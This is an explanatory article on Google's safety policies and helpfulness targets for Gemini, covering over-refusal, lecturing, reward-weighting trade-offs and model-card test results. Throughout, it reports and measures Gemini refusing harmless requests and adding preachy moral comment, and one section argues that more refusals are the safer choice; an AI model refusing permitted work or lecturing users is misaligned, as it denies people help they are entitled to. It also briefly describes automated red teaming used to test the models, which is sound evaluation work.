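# Google's helpfulness targets for Gemini: fewer refusals and less lecturing within the safety policies

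## What Google asks of Gemini: safety policies and helpfulness targets

Gemini is a family of large language models that Google introduced in 2023, and also the name of the chat app that runs on them. Google trains these models to withhold certain kinds of content, such as instructions for suicide. When a user asks for such content, the model should refuse, which means declining to do all or part of what the user asked, sometimes with only a sentence like "I cannot help with that." Google lists what Gemini must withhold in its safety policies, and a response that contains forbidden content is a policy violation. A second, much shorter list, the desiderata (Latin for "things wanted"), describes what Google wants the model to do. The safety policies are not enough on their own, because a model could follow them by refusing every request.

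Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that they could have answered helpfully within the policies. Google's recent documents call this an unjustified refusal, and researchers often call it over-refusal. These mistakes come from the same training that produces correct refusals. A language model learns from examples of dangerous requests and the responses its trainers preferred, and it generalises from whatever those requests had in common, which includes their vocabulary and subject matter as well as the danger itself. A parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed uses much the same words as a would-be poisoner. The parent's question is a borderline prompt, one that seems risky but that the model can answer within the policies.

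Lecturing, or preachiness, is unsolicited moral comment on the request or the user. For example, someone who asks for help with poker odds also gets a paragraph about gambling addiction. It is a separate fault from refusing, since both refusals and complete answers can include a lecture.

### Before the targets

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how Google balanced helpfulness against harm. The developers listed about twenty types of harm, including hate speech, medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour, and collected prompts likely to provoke each. They used a language model to revise Gemini's responses in line with Google's content policies, then trained Gemini on the revised responses. They also built a reward model, which scores responses to guide further training, using a mix of helpful responses and cases where Gemini should decline.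 They combined separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety in a weighted sum.

A weighted sum can favour the refusal of a harmless request. In an invented example that ignores factuality and weights helpfulness and safety equally, a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A good answer to the parent scores 0.8 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, because the word "poisonous" lowers its score. The refusal wins by 1 to 0.9, although the answer would have harmed nobody. Google was aware of the problem in general terms, and reported that its method dealt with most of the text harms it had found in Gemini Pro, the mid-sized model, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. The chapter on responsible deployment also listed three desired behaviours, all about factual accuracy: the model should stay faithful to a source it is given, avoid inventing facts when it has no source,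 and hedge when a question cannot be answered. The chapter had no rule for when to refuse on safety grounds or how to word a refusal.

In February 2024, Gemini's over-caution publicly embarrassed Google. The company had just added image generation to the Gemini app, and users soon shared historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that the app seemed unwilling to draw white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on a Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, the next day.

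Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and over-refused, rejecting some prompts entirely because it wrongly treated "very anodyne prompts" as sensitive. The post covers only the app's image feature, which relied on a separate model, Imagen 2, and it does not mention the desiderata. It does show a senior executive treating excess refusal as a fault in the product.

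### The safety policies

In the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini Team lists six types of content that the policies aim to prevent:

1. Child sexual abuse and exploitation
2. Hate speech, for example content that dehumanizes members of protected groups
3. Dangerous content, such as the promotion of suicide or instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
4. Harassment, for example encouragement of violence against others
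5. Sexually explicit content
6. Medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

The policies apply to every medium the model handles, so suicide instructions are off limits whether the user supplies text or a photograph.

The list for Gemini 1.5, a year earlier, had seven items. *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024), a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces it. The additional item covered personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers. In 2025 Google moved that concern into the commentary under the list. Both lists forbid medical advice only if it contradicts the consensus, whereas the 2023 harm types included all medical advice. Under the wording in both lists, a model can explain what a symptom may indicate.

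Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short standard document published with the model, still lists the six items almost word for word. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* go into more detail and add a category for gratuitous violence and gore. They rule out statements that dehumanise people or advocate discrimination on the basis of a legally protected characteristic, and give malicious comparisons to animals as an example. Google qualifies the whole list with the words "context matters" and says it will consider educational, documentary, artistic or scientific uses. Mowshowitz thought several of the categories were too broad.

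Besides the policies for the model, an app or service may have a product-level filter that can block a prompt or an answer regardless of what the model would do. Google DeepMind lists this kind of safety filtering among its measures for Gemini 3 Pro. A user who gets no answer may therefore have been blocked by a filter rather than refused by the model.

### Two versions of the desiderata

"Defining what not to do is only part of the safety story," the Gemini Team writes in *Gemini 2.5*. The team then lists two things the model should do, as it did for Gemini 1.5.

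| | Gemini 1.5 (2024), as Mowshowitz quotes it | Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the first target | Help the user | Help the user |
| What Google asks | Fulfil the request; refuse only if no response within policy can meet the user's goals | The same |
| Name of the second target | Have objective tone | Assume good intent |
| What Google asks | If the model has to refuse, "articulate it neutrally without making assumptions about user intent" | If the model has to refuse, "articulate it respectfully without making assumptions about user intent" |

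The first target did not change. Only one word changed in the instruction for the second, although its new name sounds like a new principle. The two words, "neutrally" and "respectfully", differ slightly in meaning, since a curt one-line refusal is neutral but may still strike the user as a snub. The change seems to amount to little more than that. In 2025, Google also gave the whole list an informal second title, "helpfulness".

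Mowshowitz summed up the 1.5 list as an instruction to give users what they want or else explain why not, though neither version of the list requires an explanation. Google does promise one in *Our approach to the Gemini app*, a plain-language statement for users. There it promises to be clear about why Gemini cannot respond in the rare cases where the guidelines prevent it, and to make such cases rarer over time. Google also extends the ban on guessing at intent in this statement, adding that Gemini should not "pass judgment on your point of view."

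Later model cards mention the desiderata or report tests for them without spelling them out. Google runs one automated test for policy violations and another for unjustified refusals, which measures whether the model answers borderline prompts while remaining safe. A third test measures how objective and respectful the model's tone is, especially when it refuses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for a model released in August 2026, still describes the tone test as "objective tone of model refusal", using a name that Google dropped from the list in 2025. When a score gets worse, staff read the answers that the test flagged, and Google marks the loss "non-egregious" if they judge the failures not to be serious. Google supplements these fixed tests with automated red teaming, in which AI models write prompts meant to make Gemini fail and other models judge its answers. Both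 unhelpful and dangerous answers can count as failures in red teaming.

### Refusal as a last resort

The safety policies set limits, and the helpfulness targets describe what Gemini should aim for within them. If a response that the policies permit would meet the user's goals, Gemini should give such a response. It may refuse only if there is none.

This structure differs from the weighted sum of 2023. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness could in principle make up for a policy violation, and enough concern about safety could justify refusing a permitted request. The constraint rules out both. The parent's question about cleaning products has a permitted and useful answer, so the model should give it, even if the wording is alarming. But training still works through examples and scores, so the model learns only an approximation of the rule and can misjudge which responses belong to *P*.

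Google's sentence about helping the user starts with the user's "request" and ends with the user's "goals". Mowshowitz noticed a related distinction, between goals and instructions, and called it subtle but possibly important. Often only one kind of response satisfies a literal instruction, while several may serve the goal behind it. Judging responses by goals therefore makes *G* larger and justified refusals rarer. It also gives the model latitude that users may not welcome, because the model has to infer the goal and could settle on one that is easier to satisfy.

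In one of the sample prompts in Google's statement for app users, someone asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, an internet dare that involves biting into capsules of laundry detergent. Google wants Gemini to explain in general terms what the challenge is and describe the risks, but not to give detailed instructions. That is a complete answer for someone who only wants to know what the phrase means, but at best a partial one for someone who wants to take part. On a strict reading of the desiderata, the model could refuse the second person, because no permitted response meets that person's goal and the desiderata do not mention partial answers. Google's example indicates that Gemini should instead give as much information as the policies allow, which means it does not have to decide which of the two people is asking.

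The instruction titled "Assume good intent" covers only how the model words a refusal it has already found necessary. It does not require the model to believe whatever purpose a user states, though the title could suggest that. If a user who claims to be a chemist asks for a guide to building a chemical weapon, the model should refuse politely, without hinting at an accusation. The safety policies classify content, and the guide would be just as dangerous in the hands of someone who had lied about being a chemist. A stated purpose can still matter under those policies, because Google considers context when judging whether an output is acceptable.

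### A bigot in a historical novel

A harder case is a novelist writing about a segregated town in the 1920s who asks for a bigoted politician's rally speech. In practice, requests like this come close to violating the safety policies. When Google's staff reviewed the Gemini 2.5 answers that automated tests had flagged, they found the real failures concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work. The Gemini Team gives historical fiction as its example.

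A fully compliant response would write the speech in the politician's voice and with the politician's conviction, without adding a disclaimer. It would use the arguments and flattery such a speaker would have used on that crowd, and the contempt would be plain to any reader. Whether the policies permit this depends on what the speech contains and how much weight the artistic setting carries. On its own, the app guidelines' ban on statements that advocate discrimination would rule out almost any segregationist's speech. The clause about context supports allowing it, but Google does not say how far that clause reaches. A reader could also copy the speech out of the novel and post it as propaganda, which is a reason not to allow it just because it is fiction.

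If the model judges the speech acceptable in context, the first target requires it to write the speech. If it judges that the requested speech would go too far, it still has to look for another way to help the novelist, who presumably wants a convincing scene with a convincing villain. It might write the opening of the speech directly, then turn to the crowd and convey the ugliest passages through a listener's reaction. The model would leave out the comparisons to animals and briefly note the omission. That would be enough for many novels, but less useful to a novelist who needs the full text of the speech.

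The model should refuse only if no such version would do. In a neutral refusal, it would say that it cannot write this speech, name the kind of content that prevents it, and perhaps offer to help with the rest of the chapter. It would not comment on the novelist. In a lecturing refusal, it would explain that bigotry causes real suffering, urge the novelist to consider the effect on readers, and perhaps ask why anyone would want such a speech. Both refusals withhold the same content, but the lecturing one fails the second target in both the 2024 and the 2025 wording because it speculates about the user's motives.

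The desiderata do not clearly cover a response that gives the complete speech and then adds a paragraph on the evils of racism, because the model has fulfilled the request and the second target applies only to refusals. Google evidently dislikes this behaviour too. The Gemini Team counts less "lecturing" of users among the improvements in the 2.5 models, and in its statement for app users, Google asks Gemini to summarise an uploaded article without inserting value judgments. It is less clear whether Google's tests measure lecturing that follows a full answer. The model cards describe the tone test as a measure of refusals, but a footnote to the same results refers to the model's tone "on sensitive topics", which could include a lecture added to a completed speech.

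## Google's case: answer whenever the policies allow

Google counts a refusal as a failure whenever its policies would have allowed a useful answer. In *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team calls defining what the model should do "equally important" to defining what it should not do, and it tests models for unhelpful responses as well as unsafe ones. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists over-refusals and tone as the model's main "safety limitations". It says the model sometimes refuses when an answer would not violate the policies, and that its refusals can sound "preachy".

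Google's argument is based on how refusals affect the user. A later version of *Gemini*, the report on the first models, gives "I cannot help with that because it violates X policy" as an example of a response that is harmless but does nothing for the user. It calls balancing harmlessness and helpfulness "a critical challenge".

Google's idea of a good response has changed since then. The same version of the report describes a user who wants a landing page for a credible-looking website claiming that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard, Google's previous chatbot, writes the page. Gemini instead calls the project "ethically questionable", warns about the harm of misinformation, and advises the user to look at evidence from NASA. Google presented Gemini's response as "safer and more helpful". That response would do badly against the 2025 targets, because it lectures the user and none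 of the six categories in the safety policies covers a flat-Earth website.

### Correcting refusals as well as violations

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the team first builds metrics from the safety policies and the desiderata. It turns most of them into automated tests and uses the scores to guide each new version of the model. Some safety work takes place during pre-training, when the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The team filters that collection to enforce its strictest policies. Since Gemini 2.0, the team has also measured how easily it can steer the pre-trained model towards different viewpoints and values, which helps with the later stages of training.

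The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, affects refusals most directly. The model learns to imitate examples of good responses. To find out which examples are needed, the team collects adversarial prompts, either by probing Gemini with other models and tools or from conversations in which people uncovered harmful behaviour. It then corrects responses that violate the policies, as well as refusals where a helpful answer within the policies existed. Some corrections come from people, and others from automated methods loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic researchers published in 2022 in which a language model criticises and rewrites responses according to written principles.

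Suppose Gemini had refused to tell the parent which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A corrected response might name the products to keep apart and explain what to do if someone has breathed in the gas. Google would then train Gemini on that response, much as it would on a safe replacement for a response that violated the policies.

For the first Gemini models, Google varied these principles by type of prompt. On elections, for example, the principles encouraged the model to stay neutral. *Gemini* also describes training examples that reasoned step by step from the policies, so that the models would work with a policy's concepts instead of a list of specific harms. Google mainly wanted a fix for one type of harmful prompt to carry over to others. The training should also help with borderline prompts, because a model that has learned what counts as instructions for causing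 harm is more likely to recognise that the parent is not asking for any.

After fine-tuning comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Google calls its version "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", and *Gemini 2.5* describes two sources for the reward:

- The Data Reward Model learns from human judgements. People give feedback on responses, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their preferences. It can then score new responses without a person reading each one.
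- The Critic is a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. It needs no new human data, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the rubric.

Google could use the Critic to train Gemini toward the helpfulness targets. A rubric could cover, for instance, whether the policies allowed a useful answer or whether a refusal speculated about the user's motives. The team keeps testing the model for safety and other qualities during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind listed the same broad methods for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

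### How the rule becomes a trade-off

Google's written rule is that Gemini should follow the safety policies first and help as much as possible within them. Reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent of this ordering, because the model receives a single reward for each response, which has to reflect everything the developers care about. For Gemini 2.5, the reward combines scores from the Data Reward Model and the Critic. For the first Gemini models, it was a weighted sum of helpfulness, factuality and safety scores.

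A simplified calculation shows why such a sum creates a trade-off. Leave factuality aside, and let a refusal score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A useful answer scores *H* for helpfulness and 1 − *p* for safety, where *p* is the scorer's estimate of the chance that the answer violates a policy. If helpfulness has weight *a* and safety has weight *b*, the answer earns more than the refusal when

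*aH* + *b*(1 − *p*) > *b*, which simplifies to *p* < (*a*/*b*)*H*.

The right-hand side is a cutoff. If *H* is 0.8 and safety has four times the weight of helpfulness, the cutoff is 0.2, and training favours a refusal whenever the scorer's estimated chance of a violation is above 20%. If the developers decide that the model refuses too often and halve the weight on safety, the cutoff rises to 0.4, and training now also favours an answer in cases where the estimate is between 20% and 40%. Those cases include both worried parents and would-be poisoners, so the model becomes more helpful but also commits more violations.

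Giving safety an enormous weight would not solve this problem, because the cutoff would fall almost to zero and the model would learn to refuse whenever the scorer was at all uncertain. The written rule avoids the problem by assuming that someone knows which answers the policies permit, but in training that judgment comes from a scorer that can make mistakes.

A more accurate scorer reduces both kinds of error. If it assigns a *p* of 0.05 to the answer for the parent and 0.9 to the answer for the poisoner, either cutoff gives the right result for both people. Better examples and rubrics can therefore make a model both safer and more helpful, whereas new weights only trade one kind of error for the other.

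Other developers face the same difficulty. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, write that safety training often makes language models refuse more harmless prompts as they become safer on harmful ones. They trained on both harmless and harmful prompts to keep the model from refusing by default. They also note that teaching models to reason about a prompt before answering has only partly solved the problem, which matters for Gemini 2.5 because it can reason in this way.

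### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5

According to Google's paper *Gemini 2.5*, the 2.0 models were "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models but "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests". For the 2.5 models, Google therefore focused on helpfulness and following instructions, specifically to reduce these refusals.

The table below shows the results of Google's automated tests. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line of models, Flash-Lite is cheaper still, and Pro is the most capable of the three. Each figure is the change from the Gemini 1.5 model named in the column heading. A negative figure is an improvement in the rows on violations but a decline in the other two.

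| Test | 2.0 Flash-Lite vs 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash vs 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash vs 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro vs 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −14.3 | −12.7 | −8.2 | −0.9 |
| Policy violations, text in other languages | −7.3 | −7.8 | +1.1 | −3.5 |
| Policy violations, prompts with images | +4.6 | +5.2 | +6.4 | +1.8 |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −19.7 | −13.2 | +13.6 | +14.8 |
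| Tone | +8.4 | +1.5 | +7.9 | +18.4 |

Google prints these changes with percent signs and doesn't say whether they are relative changes or percentage points, but they are almost certainly percentage points. A table in the same report, on a different kind of attack, gives both the change and the resulting rate for each model. Calculating the starting rate from those two figures gives the same result for all three Flash models only if the changes are in points. Google's model cards also describe similar scores as "absolute" changes, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a card from July 2026, labels them as percentage points.

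On this reading, 1.5 Flash must have violated the policies in at least 14.3% of the English test cases, because Flash-Lite improved on it by that much. This means 2.5 Flash still violated them in at least 6.1%. The tests focus on difficult cases, so these minimums do not describe everyday use.

The Flash models show the trade-off. Compared with 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash had 12.7 points fewer violations in English text but scored 13.2 points lower on helpfulness. 2.5 Flash scored 13.6 points higher than 1.5 Flash on helpfulness, but its reduction in English violations was smaller, at 8.2 points. From 2.0 to 2.5, helpfulness therefore rose 26.8 points, while violations rose 4.5 points in English and 8.9 points in other languages, where 2.5 Flash had slightly more violations than 1.5 Flash. Flash-Lite had the largest drops in both English violations and helpfulness.

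Violations on images rose for both 2.0 models even though they refused too much, so an increased willingness to answer cannot explain the whole rise. The team reported no egregious losses on images.

Google's figures for Pro are better. From 1.5 to 2.5, helpfulness rose by 14.8 points and violations fell in English and in other languages, although the English improvement was under one point and image violations rose. Pro also had the largest improvement in tone, at 18.4 points. However, the table omits 2.0 Pro. Without 2.0 Flash, Flash would also appear to have improved on both English safety and helpfulness from 1.5 to 2.5. Pro may have avoided the trade-off seen in Flash, or 2.0 Pro may have had the same one.

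Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash directly. The direction of change is the same on all five tests, but the sizes are not:

| Change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | Calculated from the technical report | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text (simply "text" on the card) | +4.5 | +8.7 |
| Policy violations, other languages ("multilingual" on the card) | +8.9 | +1.55 |
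| Policy violations, prompts with images | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | +26.8 | +33.5 |
| Tone | +6.4 | +12.7 |

The differences may come from changes to Google's tests, which it revises often, and Google warns against comparing results across documents. The same warning applies to Pro. In May 2025, Google reported 8.6 points fewer text violations for a preview of 2.5 Pro than for 1.5 Pro, but the later technical report put the difference at 0.9 points. The model may have become less safe in between, or the updated test may have caught violations that the old one missed, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

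Google argues that not all the measured violations are real losses of safety. An automated grader finds almost nothing to flag in a refusal, but more to flag, rightly or wrongly, when a model attempts borderline prompts. Staff who reviewed the flagged responses judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A separate group at Google also ran tests with prompts it kept from the developers, and found that 2.5 Flash was about as safe as 2.0 Flash under the content policies. This is the best support for Google's view that it made the model more helpful with little loss of safety, since the developers could not have tuned the model to those prompts. But Google describes the result only as "similar", without giving figures, so there could have been a small decline.

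### Automated red teaming

Google adds automated red teaming because a fixed set of test prompts can miss problems that nobody thought to include. *Gemini 2.5* describes it as a game between the model under test and a population of attackers. Both the attackers and the judges are Gemini models. The attackers write in ordinary language, have no access to the tested model's inner workings, and use the judges' scores as a reward to improve their next attempts.

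Google gives the attackers and judges starting material, including policy guidelines, topics in the news and past incidents. Policy experts write some of the guidelines, and Gemini drafts others for people to review. The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour in each area, and the team turns them into new tests and training data. A needless refusal that an attacker provokes can therefore become an example for the next round of fine-tuning.

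The team reports how often this process found violations of the policy on dangerous content and how often it found what it calls helpfulness violations:

| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous-content violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

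Because the attackers are trying to make the model fail, these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users run into either problem. They are more useful for comparing models. From 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, helpfulness violations fell from 8.9% to 6.1% and dangerous-content violations from 43.5% to 24.3%, a much clearer improvement in safety than in the fixed tests. From 2.0 to 2.5, Flash again became a little more helpful and a little less safe, with helpfulness violations down by 1.5 points and dangerous-content violations up by 1.7.

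The two methods give opposite results for 2.0 Flash, however. It was 13.2 points less helpful than 1.5 Flash on the fixed tests but more helpful in automated red teaming, where helpfulness violations fell from 9.5% to 8.1%. The methods may measure different things. According to the model card for 2.5 Flash, the fixed test measures whether the model follows instructions while remaining safe, so refusing a harmless request should lower the score. In red teaming, an attacker looking for unhelpful answers could also succeed with a request that the model attempts but handles badly. Both results could be correct if 2.0 Flash refused more often but otherwise gave better answers.

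Google uses the red-teaming figures to illustrate a "consistent reduction" in helpfulness violations and calls the 2.5 models its most helpful to date. But the first reduction came with 2.0 Flash, one of the models that Google says refused too much. Because the red-teaming figures improved while needless refusals were getting worse, they are weak evidence that such refusals later became rarer, and the fixed tests are better evidence.

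## The case that fewer refusals cost safety

A model that follows instructions more readily will also follow some that it should refuse. Gemini usually has only the words of a conversation to judge by, and someone planning to poison a person can write the way a worried parent would. This argument doesn't assume that Google is careless or that refusals are good in themselves.

Wrongly refusing the parent does less harm than helping the poisoner. The parent loses a few minutes and can read the label on the bottle or ring a poison helpline. A poisoner who gets useful instructions may kill someone, and correcting the model later cannot take back the answer. On this reasoning, a developer should accept many unjustified refusals to prevent one serious policy violation. The argument is strong for dangerous content but weaker for the sexual and hateful passages that made up most of the confirmed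 failures in Gemini 2.5, because a rally speech that comes out too hateful for a novel does less damage than a working recipe for poison.

### Moving the refusal threshold

An invented example shows how the two errors are connected. A test contains 1,000 prompts that all look borderline. Of these, 800 have a useful answer within the policies. The other 200 are harmful, and answering them would violate the policies. The model estimates the chance of a violation for each prompt and refuses when its estimate is above a threshold.

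| Model's estimate of the chance of a violation | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 560 | 20 |
| 20% to 40% | 140 | 60 |
| Above 40% | 100 | 120 |

With the threshold at 20%, the model refuses 240 harmless prompts and answers 20 harmful ones. If the developers raise the threshold to 40%, it refuses 100 harmless prompts and answers 80 harmful ones. The whole change comes from the 200 prompts in the middle row. The model cannot tell them apart, so it cannot answer the 140 harmless ones without also answering the 60 harmful ones.

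Suppose a newer model is better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. It puts 740 harmless and 10 harmful prompts below 20%, 35 harmless and 15 harmful between 20% and 40%, and 25 harmless and 175 harmful above 40%.

| Model and threshold | Unjustified refusals | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 20% | 240 | 20 |
| Older model, 40% | 100 | 80 |
| Newer model, 20% | 60 | 10 |
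| Newer model, 40% | 25 | 25 |

If the developers leave the threshold at 20%, the newer model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, which is what Google wants from better training. If they raise it to 40%, the newer model makes far fewer unjustified refusals but commits five more violations than the older model did at 20%. They have then given up all of the safety gain from better judgment, and slightly more, to reduce refusals. A critic can therefore accept that Google's models have become better at recognising harm and still object to how Google used the improvement.

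### Gemini 2.5 and the missing model card

The best published evidence for this position comes from the change from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, when helpfulness and violations both rose. Google reported an 8.7-percentage-point rise in text violations on the 2.5 Flash model card, or 87 more per 1,000 test prompts.

The first complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 was that Google had published no safety results for it. Google released the model in late March. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no model card, and that critics saw this as a breach of public commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The commitments to the government dated from a meeting the Biden administration convened in July 2023.

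The card that Google then published, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson told the magazine that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. That plan matched the practice described in the card, which was to publish one detailed report per model family. The next was due once the 2.5 series was generally available.

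When Google published a model card late, the public could use the model for weeks before anyone outside Google could check whether it had become safer or less safe, though the delay did not itself make the model less safe. Google has since become faster, and released the Gemini 3 Pro card in the same month as the model. The complaint about length has continued, and Mowshowitz still called the card for the next Pro model "thin" in his 2026 review, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

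### How much the manual review can settle

Google responds to figures like those for 2.5 Flash by citing its manual review. It has used the same sentence on all seven cards for its main models from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, saying the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Google used it both for 3.1 Pro, where no measure of violations rose by more than about a tenth of a point, and for 3.8 Flash, where violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points, so it gives readers little help in judging either result.

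It also combines false positives with non-egregious failures, which can be real violations. Google does not publish how many of the losses were of each kind.

The older model in the invented example shows why the split matters. Raising its threshold from 20% to 40% produced 60 more violations. Suppose the automated grader catches all of them and also wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. The model now answers 140 more harmless prompts, which adds 7 false alarms, so flagged answers rise by 67. If reviewers consider 58 of the 60 real violations not egregious, then 65 of the 67 new flags, or 97%, fit Google's description. Google's reply would be accurate, but violations would still have risen, as the critics say. With a much worse grader, nearly all the new flags could be false alarms, and Google's reply would fully answer the criticism. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

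The review is also limited because staff check only the answers that the automated test flagged. They can remove false alarms but will not find violations that the test missed, so their corrections can only make the model look safer.

The reviewers are also Google's own employees. So are the specialists who carry out manual red teaming, although they work outside the team that develops the model. They belong to the company's Trust & Safety organisation, according to Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They found "similar or improved" safety compared with the previous model, again without figures. Google has also used testers from outside the company for the most severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model that Google launched in autumn 2026, has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful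 manipulation.

Finally, the model cards report changes in violation rates but not the rates themselves. Gemini 3 Pro's text violation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro's, which could mean a fall from 12% to 1.6% or from 50% to 39.6%. Either way, 2.5 Pro violated the policies in at least 10.4% of the test cases. All seven cards also describe unjustified refusals as "low" without giving a rate.

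### The model cards from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google began using the current model card format in November 2025 with the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) followed in December. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February 2026, followed by *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) in May, the cards for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash over the summer, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) in September. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A negative figure is an improvement for violations and unjustified refusals, and a positive figure is an improvement for tone.

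| Comparison | Violations, text | Violations, other languages | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash vs 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro vs 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash vs 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
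| 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

The +3.7 in the last column means that Gemini 3 Pro refused more borderline prompts without good reason than 2.5 Pro did. Google DeepMind marks the change "non-egregious", a label it uses only for losses, and from the 3.6 Flash card onwards it prints "Lower is better" beside the figure. The 3 Pro card is easy to misread because Google DeepMind describes the test there as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which suggests that a higher score is better.

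If Google were still giving up safety to reduce refusals, unjustified refusals would fall while violations rose. On text, only 3.1 Pro shows this pattern, and its changes are close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro shows the reverse, with far fewer text violations and more unjustified refusals, as do 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 Flash on a smaller scale. The two errors often move in opposite directions, which supports the critics' account of how reducing refusals can weaken safety, but the results don't support the claim that Google kept loosening its models after 2.5 Flash.

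Gemini 3 Flash is the best evidence on Google's side. Its text violation rate was 3.1 points lower than that of 2.5 Flash, the model whose 2025 figures were awkward for Google, and its rate of unjustified refusals was 10.4 points lower. It resembles the newer model in the invented example, which improves on both measures because it is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Google built 3 Flash on 3 Pro, a more capable model, which may explain the improvements.

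The remaining losses do not fit a simple trade-off between refusals and safety. In 3.7 Flash, text violations and unjustified refusals both rose slightly and tone also got worse, though Google DeepMind said the model performed "similarly" to its predecessor. In 3.8 Flash, violations in other languages rose by 5.4 points, a loss that Google acknowledged in the text of the card and called slight. Unjustified refusals rose too, so a general willingness to answer is an unlikely cause of the violations.

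Many of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Google says it expects some variation in these results, but it does not publish the number of prompts or a margin of error. Suppose a test had 1,000 prompts and two equally good models each failed about 100 of them, independently of each other. Their scores would differ by a percentage point or more almost half the time.

The changes reported on separate model cards can't be reliably added together, because Google keeps changing the automated graders and the prompts. The four updates from 3.5 to 3.8 Flash add up to about 4.5 points fewer text violations and 3 points more unjustified refusals than 3 Flash, but these totals are correct only if each model scored the same as the new model on one card and as the baseline on the next. 3.6 Flash, for example, may have had quite different refusal rates on the July and August tests. The Pro and Flash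 rows also start from different models. The baseline for tone is slightly unclear on the cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, where it is Gemini 3 Flash according to a footnote but the previous model according to the column heading. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card.

The tone column may cover only refusals, so the score could improve while the model kept lecturing in complete answers. The score could also change because the model had started refusing different requests, even if it worded its refusals as before. On the card for 3.8 Flash, Google changed "refusal" to "responses" in its description of the test but didn't say whether the test itself had changed. None of this has much bearing on safety, because the tone of a refusal doesn't change what it withholds.

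### When the danger depends on who asks

Even a model with excellent judgment can't tell some harmful requests from harmless ones, because the prompts are identical. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may both ask Gemini to find the weaknesses in the same program. Gemini has to rate the two prompts as equally risky, so at any refusal threshold it will either refuse the engineer or help the criminal.

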